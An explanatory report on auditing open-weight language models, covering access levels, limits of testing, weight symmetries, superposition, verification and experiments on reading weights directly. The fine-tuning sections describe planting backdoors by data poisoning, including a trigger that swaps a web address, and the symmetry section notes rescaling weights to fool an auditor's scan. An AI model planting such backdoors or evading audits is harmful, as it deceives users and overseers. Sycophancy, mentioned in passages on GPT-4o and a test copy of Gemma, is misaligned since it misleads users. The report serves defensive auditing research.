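# Auditing open-weight language models: what weights, activations and outputs reveal about behaviour

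## What does an auditor of an open-weight model have to work with?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Most people use one through a website or an app, while the network stays on the developer's servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. Examples include Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers usually don't publish the training data.

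An audit is an organised attempt to find out how an open-weight model behaves, especially whether it does anything its users would not expect or want. Auditors of ordinary software can read its source code, but the code that runs a language model is short and generic, and almost everything specific to the model's behaviour is in its weights. The smallest Gemma 3 has 270 million weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions.

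### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 3 270M has 18 layers and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, according to *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), an experiment on detecting tampered models.

Suppose a model has to continue the text "billing.northwind.", the beginning of a web address. The model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) per token. These vectors have a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

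Those vectors then pass through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of this process. Each position in the text has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions, which is how "billing" can affect what the model writes two tokens later. Its MLP, or feed-forward part, works on one position at a time.

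After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit: the dot product of the token's row with the final vector. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software then samples, which means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, or it takes the most likely token. It adds the chosen token to the text and starts again. The sampling rule is not part of the weights, and whoever runs the model can change it.

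An auditor can examine the model's weights, activations and outputs. The weights are the tables and matrices, which stay the same whatever anyone types. The activations are the vectors in the residual stream and everything else the layers compute while the model processes a particular text, and they exist only during that processing. The outputs are the scores and text the model produces. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory. The comparison is useful to an auditor because the weights, like a compiled program, cover every possible input but are very hard to read. A record of the activations, like a snapshot of memory, covers only one run.

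### Levels of access

The modern argument about access starts with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At that time, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading commercial models were black-box, meaning that auditors sent inputs and read outputs. The paper contrasts this with white-box access, which covers weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further, and describes degrees of grey-box access in between. It treats access to training data, documentation, code and internal test results as a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access.

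The main argument for giving auditors access to a model's internals is that it helps them search for failures. An auditor can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. However many inputs the model passes, the auditor can't rule out a failure without further assumptions. Access to the internals lets the auditor use gradients to guide the search. A gradient measures how the output would change if each number inside the model changed slightly, so a program can use it to work towards an input that breaks the model. Auditors can also change the activations directly, or train the model a little further to see whether a dormant ability comes back.

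Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can collect examples in which the model does not adjust its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier cannot predict the user's declared politics from the activations, that is stronger evidence against sycophancy, since the model would have nothing to adjust to. But this inference depends on the quality of the classifier, because a weak one may miss information that later layers can use.

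The argument draws on a survey of techniques, many of them developed on image models, rather than on an experiment in which teams with different access audited the same language model. Later studies made such comparisons, and deeper access did not give better results in all of them. The paper acknowledges that gradients are harder to exploit on text, because tokens are discrete, and that human-written prompts were among the most effective attacks on language models. It concludes that white-box and outside-the-box access are necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient.

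*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum that any audit needs, because outputs are evidence of how the system behaves in use. This is compatible with studying the weights. An odd pattern in the weights matters to users only if it changes what the model writes, and an auditor has to check the outputs to see whether it does.

Auditors of closed models still have to negotiate for all this. As of January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described outside access to leading systems as often black-box and dependent on the developer's discretion. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip the negotiation, but the labels "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" don't describe their access very well. Papers also apply the labels differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock,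 Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify training the model on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while the 2024 paper classifies it as white-box. It is therefore safer to list what the auditor has.

| What the auditor has | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Asking questions, trying attacks, counting how often an answer appears | Rare behaviour; the model without the service's own filters |
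| Chat with token probabilities | Measuring how likely an answer is without drawing it thousands of times | The internal cause of a high or low probability |
| Control of the raw prompt format | Removing the chat markers, starting the model's answer for it, having it continue plain text | The internal cause, again |
| Activations and gradients | Watching or changing the internal state on a chosen text; guided search for bad inputs | States that none of the chosen texts produces |
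| Weights alone | Inspecting the matrices without running any text | A standard for what is normal in this model |
| Weights plus a trusted base model | Subtracting one set of weights from the other and studying only the change | Problems that the base model already had |

The raw prompt format is the single long string that a chat model receives, in which special markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A hosted service normally inserts these markers itself. Someone running the model locally can write the whole string by hand, with or without the markers, and so put the model into situations that the chat window never produces. They also have everything else in the table except possibly the last row, which depends on whether the starting model is available and can be trusted.

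### Reading the weights and running the model

The term "white-box" covers two activities that have little in common in practice. In static analysis, the auditor examines the weights as a file and, by Bulut's definition, runs no text through the model. In the other, the auditor runs the model on chosen texts and observes or changes what happens inside it.

Static analysis appeals to people who worry about hidden behaviour because the weights that produce it are always in the file. If a model misbehaves only when a secret phrase appears, testing won't reveal the misbehaviour until someone enters that phrase. Bulut gives this as a reason to try static analysis, but says it does not prove that static analysis is better than testing.

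An auditor who studies a model's activations as it runs must choose the inputs, which is also one limitation of black-box testing, but the findings relate directly to something the model is doing. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) audit models on a simulated credit-scoring task. They look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to gender, shift each applicant's internal representation along it, and check whether the predicted credit risk changes. Across four simulated decision tasks, this method often indicated substantial bias where a standard test that changed the words of the input found little.

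Researchers differ on where reading a model's weights ends and running the model begins. One set of instructions in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) permits any analysis of the weights but forbids running the network or any layer of it. Bulut's script would break that rule, because it feeds the embeddings of single tokens through the last layer's MLP. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads the suspect model's weights using internal states from the base model, so it requires running the base model but not the suspect one.

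The ability to calculate is separate from access to the weights. Researchers at MIT had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read the raw weights of small networks. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a replication of that work, relays a critic's point that only three of the original experiments used raw weights alone, while every experiment on a language model also used Python code. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) separates the two by design, giving language models a calculator that they can call as they audit small clinical prediction networks. Readers therefore need to know what else an auditor had before they can interpret a claim that something was found "from the weights".

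### What changes when the weights are public

The most obvious advantage of open weights is that a downloaded model doesn't change, so a sceptical second team can rerun every test on it a year later. A company can update or withdraw a hosted model while outsiders are testing it, and often gives them little time. Charnock and colleagues note that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

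Access to the weights also lets an auditor calculate the exact probability that a model will write a specific text. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of writing a particular harmful sentence on each attempt, an auditor who draws a thousand samples has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 1,000). With the weights, the auditor can run the sentence through the model once and multiply together the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. A broad category such as "rude answers" has too many possible wordings to add up, so the auditor still has to estimate its probability by sampling.

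A download rarely includes the training data, so the auditor has to use the model's responses to infer what it was trained on. In the terms of the 2024 paper, the auditor has full white-box access but hardly any outside-the-box access.

An audit of an open-weight model covers one particular file, and a version that somebody retrains the next day may need its own audit. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) surveys the difficulties that arise once weights are public. Users can switch off any filter that came with the model, retrain the model and publish the result. In April 2025 OpenAI released an excessively sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, and then restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. The survey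 lists identifying a model among its 16 open problems. With current methods, working out which models on the sharing site Hugging Face descend from which others would take millions of pairwise comparisons.

The survey also shows that developers' own reports give an outside auditor little to start from. It covers ten widely downloaded language-model families released in 2025, one per organisation. Six of the ten reports had at least a sentence on curating training data for safety. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of what happens when someone deliberately retrains the model to be harmful. None of the ten reports mentioned training to resist such tampering, releasing the model in stages, or tracing modified copies. Developers may have done work they did not report, as the survey notes, but an outside auditor cannot build on it.

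### Fine-tuning, adapters and backdoors

Most modified versions come from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. For example, a company might fine-tune a general model on its own code. The model it starts from is the base model, and Bulut calls the fine-tuned version being inspected an "update".

A full fine-tune can change every weight, while a LoRA adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to some of the matrices. The model then uses W + BA in place of a matrix W, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 correction, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, needs 131,072, less than 1% as many. Adapters therefore take few resources to train and are easy to share.

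Fine-tuning is also a convenient way to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input, the trigger, activates. Attackers usually do this by data poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair a prompt containing the trigger with the output they want. In Bulut's main experiment, the model writes code that contacts web addresses. It normally uses the address named in the task, but when the prompt contains the trigger phrase, it replaces billing.northwind.test with billing.northwind.invalid. Both addresses are harmless dummies, but the same backdoor in a real coding assistant could send a customer's data to a stranger. The team receiving the update does not know the trigger phrase and has no particular reason to type it.

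### Known answers

If an auditor finds nothing wrong with a downloaded model, ordinarily nobody can tell whether the auditor is right. Research on auditing methods therefore needs ground truth, an answer known independently of the audit. One source is text documented as part of a model's training data, which researchers can use to check claims about what the model has memorised. The other is planted behaviour, where researchers train a backdoor into a model, give the model to an auditor, and score the auditor's findings.

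The test set also needs clean models. An auditor who flags every model will catch every backdoor, so a detection rate is only informative alongside the false positive rate, the share of clean models that the auditor wrongly flags. Most of the 1,520 fine-tunes that Bulut made of Gemma 3 270M were clean, and some contained a harmless hidden rule.

Training a model to have a hidden behaviour does not always work. Bulut tested every update before any review began and found that the main backdoor worked in 47 of 48 models. Another 64 models were trained with hidden rules proposed by a language model, and only 29 of them passed the check. An auditor who found nothing in the other 35 might well have been right.

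## If the weights determine every output, why can they not simply be read?

A model's weights and architecture fix the probability of every next token after every possible text, but that doesn't mean anyone can work out from the file how the model will behave. Similarly, the rules of chess fix whether White can force a win, but nobody has computed the answer.

There is little dispute that a network's weights contain the information needed to determine its behaviour. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, planted flaws in small medical networks and had a language model look for them. They write that a network's weights "hold a complete description of its behavior". Strictly, behaviour also depends on the arithmetic used to run the network. Some of the networks that the language model repaired by editing weights stopped working when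 the researchers ran them with 16-bit numbers. The dispute is about how hard it is to compute the answer from the weights, and whether testing is weak enough to justify the effort.

### How much random testing misses

Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, and an auditor tries 1,000 prompts at random. The chance that none of them triggers the misbehaviour is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. Exact token probabilities don't help much here. They remove the need to sample the same prompt repeatedly, but the auditor still has to find a prompt that triggers the misbehaviour.

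In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the same chance for tests of several sizes. In the table, 520 prompts is the size of AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed.

| Prompts that cause the behaviour | All 520 tests clean | All 2,100 clean | All 10,000 clean | All 100,000 clean |
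|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

An auditor who sees no failures in n tests can still put an upper bound on the failure rate p. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n clean tests, equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that do not appear in a trial, though *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that recording no cases doesn't show that a drug is harmless. For 1,000 clean tests the bound is 0.3%. A service that handles a million prompts a day could have a failure rate below that and still fail almost 3,000 times a day.

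Testing is still useful, and Kaur argues against people who conclude that it is worthless. If a behaviour appears on 1% of prompts, 299 tests bring the chance of missing it below 5%. If it appears on one prompt in 10,000, meeting the same standard takes 29,956 tests, which is tedious but possible with a downloaded model.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Test writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle the others. If the prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 1,000 prompts provide only about as much information as 290 independent ones. Making the tests resemble real use is harder. Kaur compared AdvBench and another standard set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each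 other and 0.057 to the real queries. A clean result on the benchmark sets no upper bound on the failure rate in real use unless there is some reason to think that the model treats both kinds of prompt alike.

Ordinary prompts may never contain a backdoor's trigger, so testing with them may not reveal it. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which allows 262,144³, or about 1.8 × 10^16, three-token triggers. Testing them all would take around 570 years at a million tests a second. The case for reading the weights is that the smallest Gemma 3 model has only 270 million of them, and they determine its response to every one of those sequences.

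### Searching instead of sampling

Auditors try known attacks and follow up odd answers rather than choosing prompts at random, which can greatly change the strength of the evidence they get. Kaur gives an invented example of a search that succeeds on 90% of the models that have a problem and raises a false alarm on 10% of those that don't. If this search finds nothing, that result is nine times as likely for a model without the problem as for a model with it. Random testing would need about 4,400 clean prompts to give equally strong evidence that a model fails on one prompt in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000.

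This example depends entirely on the 90% figure, which auditors can learn only by trying their search on models known to have the problem. Trials are also easy to miscount. If an expert chooses each of a hundred prompts based on the previous answer, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

A guided search for a trigger phrase works when partly correct guesses give different results from entirely wrong ones. If half of the phrase makes the bad output slightly more likely, the search can build towards the whole phrase. But if only the exact phrase has any effect, every wrong guess gives the same result, and the auditor can only keep guessing.

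Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often small transformers would output a given token when this happens too rarely to observe by random sampling. One method searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for oversampling them. Another fits a distribution to the model's logits and extrapolates into the tail. Both gave better estimates than random sampling, and the search method gave the better estimates of the two.

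Search has trouble with very rare outputs, however. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no input that produced them, so its estimate was zero. An existing method that recombines activations avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, just as six successive one-in-ten steps make one in a million. It often had less bias than the older activation method, but the older one did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. The models they tested had at most four layers. The methods also need activations or gradients, so an auditor with only a chat window couldn't use them.

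In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures in ordinary use at scale. They measure how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. They could predict failures across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method is useful for behaviour that becomes gradually more likely as queries get closer to what triggers it. If the trigger is a secret phrase that resembles none of the test queries, there would be no trend to extrapolate.

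### Different weights, same function

The simplest problem with reading the weights is that very different sets of weights can do exactly the same thing. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by a weight and applies tanh, an S-shaped function for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The network then multiplies each unit's result by an outgoing weight and adds the products.

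| Version | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 | Weight out of unit 1 | Weight out of unit 2 | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 2 | −5 | −1.82 |
| Units swapped | 1 | 3 | −5 | 2 | −1.82 |
| Signs of unit 1 flipped | −3 | 1 | −2 | −5 | −1.82 |

The outputs also agree at every other x. Swapping the units only changes the order in which their terms are added, and flipping both signs of a unit leaves its term unchanged. Even without sign flips, 16 hidden units can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways.

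Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue these symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, so flipping the signs of its weights can change the network's output, but doubling the weights going in and halving the weights going out does not. In the standard form of attention, the query and key matrices, which determine how much each position draws on the others, can change in infinitely many ways without affecting the result.

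Most current language models use gated feed-forward layers, in which each hidden unit multiplies a plain weighted sum by a second, nonlinear value. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) shows that reordering the units leaves the layer's output unchanged, as long as all the matrices involved change together. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that sign flips also preserve the output, because they affect only the plain sum. Multiplying that sum by any nonzero number and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number has no effect on the output either. An auditor who flags a unit for its unusually large outgoing weights may therefore be detecting only a choice of scale, and an attacker who knows how the auditor's scan works could rescale the weights to fool it.

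Symmetry complicates the analysis of weights, but it hides no information. It causes little trouble when an auditor compares a fine-tuned model with its base, because ordinary fine-tuning starts from the base model's units in their existing order. For unrelated models, *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that line up the units first or give the same answer for every ordering. Researchers can also use symmetry as a test, by permuting a model's hidden units and checking whether an auditor's verdict changes.

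### More features than units

Even after lining up the units, an auditor has to find out what they do, and a unit often has no single function. A "feature" is something that a network represents, such as an object, an idea or an intermediate result. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature a direction instead of its own unit.

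Three features can fit into two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart, for example A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). When only B is active, the units have values −0.5 and 0.87. The next layer can test for each feature by taking the dot product of these values with the feature's direction. B scores 1, while A and C score −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. If A and B are active together, each scores only 0.5, so the scheme works best when few features are active at once. Unit 1 takes part in all three features and unit 2 in both B and C, so someone looking for a unit that detects only B would not find one.

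*Toy Models of Superposition* warned that it was very unclear how far its results applied to real networks, but later work treats superposition as normal in large models. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) says these models appear to use at least hundreds of millions of features. Researchers try to separate these features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites work that applied them to Gemma 2 2B, and notes that some features have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

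Sparse autoencoders learn from activations, so they fall outside static analysis. Researchers have turned some very small networks back into code by reading their weights. But a rule such as "swap the address when this phrase appears" may not have a unit, or even a handful of units, dedicated to it.

### The cost of a proof

A computer can sometimes prove whether a small network obeys a given rule. Once someone fixes which ReLU units are on and which are off, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can check whether any input that produces that pattern breaks the rule. But 300 units can have up to 2^300 on-off patterns, about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to check one by one.

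*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that splits the problem into cases only where it has to, and used it to prove several properties of aircraft networks with 300 ReLU units each. It also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a complete verifier can take exponential time, while an incomplete one is faster but can't settle every case.

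Verifying networks with more than a few million neurons remains a challenge in practice, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). A language model applies its layers at every position in the text, so the number of units a verifier must track grows with the length of the prompt. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) examines whether any input to a transformer encoder, a close relative of a language model, produces a given result. For some expressive types of encoder, no program can determine this in every case. Limiting the input length makes the problem solvable in principle, but still hard.

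Looking for a backdoor trigger is harder still. Anyone can check a claim that a network breaks a rule on a certain input by running that input, but checking a claim that a trigger works on every input is itself a hard verification problem. Wurm (2026) made this precise in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* for ReLU networks and triggers built from a finite set of values. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no manageable number of ordinary robustness checks can replace the search for a trigger.

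These are worst-case results, and Wurm acknowledges that a particular downloaded model may be much easier to check. A proof also needs an exact statement of what the model must not do. A rule like "never contact an address outside this list" could be exact enough, but "never manipulate the user" is too vague.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect efficiently

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in certain classifiers so that no efficient method can detect it, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems, including lattice problems used in cryptography, can't be solved quickly. It covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so it doesn't show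 that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a transformer trained on text in the ordinary way.

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that data poisoning can't give an attacker this kind of cryptographic advantage. If training on a certain number of labelled examples teaches the model which prompts count as triggers, a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was not.

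Kaneko's proof is less reassuring to an auditor than it sounds. It assumes the defender already has prompts labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which someone who has just downloaded a model does not have. It covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who write the weights directly, as the publisher of an open-weight model can.

### Both methods on the same small networks

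The networks of Nusrat and Nusrat are small enough to audit both by reading their weights and by testing them. Each of the main networks has 433 parameters and decides whether a radiotherapy planning request should go to a physicist. The researchers trained three of them with a hidden trigger, a narrow range of target volumes in which the network lets through requests that it should escalate. Claude Opus 5.5, working from the weights without tools or code, found the trigger in one network. With up to 150 test requests and no weights, it found the trigger in a different one. It missed the trigger in the third network both ways. It found every other planted flaw that it looked for by testing, and did so faster than by reading weights.

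Nusrat and Nusrat also had a program containing the correct rules, something nobody has for a chat model. They compared all 21 networks in their main set with this program on about 400,000 requests. The comparison took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one.

An auditor who can test only a small fraction of a model's possible inputs may find a behaviour in minutes that an auditor with the weights never finds, even though the weights determine it. Researchers can't predict from theory which auditor will do better on a real language model, so they have to compare them on models with planted behaviours.

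## Can anyone tell what a network does from its raw weights?

In November 2026, four researchers at MIT pasted the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network into a prompt as plain text and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra which game the network had learned. Astra had no code, no calculator and no way to run the network. It correctly answered Breakout, with 99% confidence. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reports that Astra also named the other three games the researchers tried: Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway.

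They conclude that leading language models can "natively" read and write weights, and suggest that one model could eventually audit another without running it. Critics replied within days. Most accepted the results but doubted that reading a toy network's weights this way amounts to understanding what the network does.

### What Astra had to work with

Astra did not have the same access in all of the MIT experiments. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, sorted them by whether Astra could use Python and whether it could run the network. These are the ones that involve an existing network:

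| Task | Weights | Python? | Ran the network? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that fails to drive a simulated car over a ramp | 172,000 | No | No, but saw a recording of one failure | 0% to 100% success |
| Name a small language model's training language and find its copying heads | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 3 of 3 |
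| Pick the sycophantic copy of Gemma 3 | 270 million | Yes | No | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Yes | Yes, on up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 |
| Improve Qwen3.5's score on a maths test | 800 million | Yes | Yes, on up to 50 batches of problems | 7.9% to 48.1% |

In the remaining experiments, Astra wrote new networks that play simple games or Go. Maier (2026) says in *Weight-Space Programming* that this shows Astra can turn a hand-designed algorithm into weights, but is no evidence that it understands weights produced by training.

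The sycophancy test is the closest of these to a real audit. Astra received two copies of Gemma 3 270M and had to identify the one trained to agree with its user. It could analyse the weights with Python but not run either copy, and it failed in all four attempts. The researchers then let it choose texts and see the attention patterns for them, which show how much each position in a text draws on the others. With these it picked the right copy in all three pairs, though Maier points out that guessing would achieve this one time in eight.

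The maths result got the most attention, and the argument was mostly over what to call it. Takehi and colleagues write that Astra identified a fault in Qwen's weights that made it repeat itself endlessly, and fixed it by editing 0.016% of them. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt had already mentioned looping as a possible problem, and that Astra confirmed it by looking at text Qwen had generated. Astra then wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, used them to find a direction in the activations that corresponded to looping, and changed the weights to push against it. Researchers already called this technique activation steering. The repair reduced the share of answers that ran into the length limit from 93% to 33%, but Astra relied on Qwen's outputs and activations as well as its weights.

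### The first layer as a map

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, started a three-day replication the day after the MIT post appeared. They ran the game test three times on each of the four networks, and both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right answer all 12 times. On the image generators, the two models scored 9 of 9 and 8 of 9. The team then shuffled the numbers within each matrix, which keeps all the values but attaches them to the wrong connections. Both models' accuracy fell to chance, so they had been using the weights rather than just guessing from the prompt.

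Much of the information the shuffle destroyed was about which part of the board each weight relates to, and what kind of object. Each network receives a 10 × 10 grid with five input channels per cell, with labels such as "agent", "moving objects" and "reward targets". Each of these 500 inputs connects to 32 units in the first layer, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights, or 93%, correspond to a known cell and a known kind of object.

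Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, turned these 16,000 weights into heatmaps with three lines of Python. For each input, the code combines the 32 weights that leave it into a single size:

size = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

The size is 2.8 if all 32 weights are 0.5, and 0.11 if they are all 0.02. Colouring each cell by this number gives one small map per channel. In the agent channel, the map for Breakout shows a bright row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. The map for Pong shows a column, the one for Pac-Man shows the corridors of a maze, and the one for Freeway shows a vertical band up the middle.

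The maps arise because training changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the value of its input. If an input is always zero, its weights never move from their small starting values. The Breakout paddle never leaves the bottom row, so only that row of the agent channel gets large weights. The first-layer weights therefore show fairly directly where each kind of object appeared. The last layer of the image generators is similar. It connects hidden units to pixels, and Maier notes that its weights are already close to drawings of the shape.

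Goedecke argues that a person shown the heatmaps without labels could name at least three of the games, so Astra's answers are not superhuman research. Goedecke does grant that working out the picture from a long list of numbers without code is superhuman mental arithmetic. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) report separate evidence that Astra can do this. They gave it the raw colour values of a small image as a text file, without the image's dimensions or any hint of the subject. Astra's best guess, a playing card and probably the jack of spades, was correct.

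Results from weaker models show why the shuffled controls matter. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) found that a model small enough to run on a laptop could name Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, taking between 46 and 65 minutes for each. When Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 33 times per game, it was right in 50 of 132 attempts (38%), compared with 17 of 116 (15%) on shuffled weights. The model extracted some information from the weights, but was much less reliable than three correct answers in a row had suggested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

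*Same Fix, Different Weights* describes a test without a labelled grid, which is an unusually helpful input. The networks played four Atari games from the bytes of the console's memory, and Claude had to name each game from the weights, without tools or a list of candidates. It was right in 14 of 15 attempts on three of the games and in none of five on the fourth. Every correct answer combined the actions that the output layer distinguished with the few memory bytes that had outsized weights. Claude could find those bytes by reading the weights, but it had to recall what each byte stores in a particular Atari game.

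Language models can also misinterpret a network by relying on what they remember about common datasets. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested language models on small image classifiers. A network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs suggests CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, even without examining the weights. In one example, the language model interpreted a patch of forest in a satellite-image classifier as a frog, one of the CIFAR-10 classes.

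### Where things are, and what they do

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment to test whether Astra was reading more than layout. In Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. In the second game, the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that fires upwards. In the third, the player moves along the middle row and shoots at targets above and below, and missed shots wrap around the screen and can hit the player. Astra had three attempts at each game.

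Astra recovered the layout every time. It described the nine mole holes in a three-by-three grid and identified that the asteroid's goal was on the bottom row. Astra also examined a Whac-A-Mole network from an earlier and shorter training run of ten million steps. That network made use of only six holes, and Astra identified exactly those six. If it had merely been recalling the usual Whac-A-Mole board, it would have reported nine.

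Astra mostly failed to work out the rules. It thought that the player collected moles by stepping on them and avoided the whacking action. It called the asteroid game Frogger all three times and never noticed that the hazards came from the spaceship. It did better in one attempt at the shooting game, where it reasoned that a player who never leaves the middle row must be using "up" and "down" for something other than moving. It guessed, with 64% confidence, that these actions fire at targets. In the other two attempts, it described the targets as things to catch.

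These mistakes matter for auditing because an auditor can see from the first layer that a network responds to a certain part of the board, but not what it does in response. Suppose a coding assistant has unusually strong weights for a particular phrase. The auditor knows that the phrase matters, but the model might use it to recognise a programming language or as a cue to send a customer's data elsewhere. To find out which, the auditor has to follow the calculation through the later layers.

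### Turning a network back into code

In one case, AI models did recover a network's full workings from its weights. Goworek and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and a separate run of Astra to translate a network that plays Breakout into Python. Astra had written the network, choosing the weights itself instead of training them. Both models had the weights, the architecture and the rules of the game, and they could analyse the weights with Python, but their instructions did not allow them to run any part of the network. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tested.

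The programs also show how the network plays. Two units work out the ball's direction, and another four calculate where it will come down, allowing for bounces off the walls. The second layer then steers the paddle to that spot. The network ignores the bricks. The translators still reproduced its outputs when the team told them nothing about the game.

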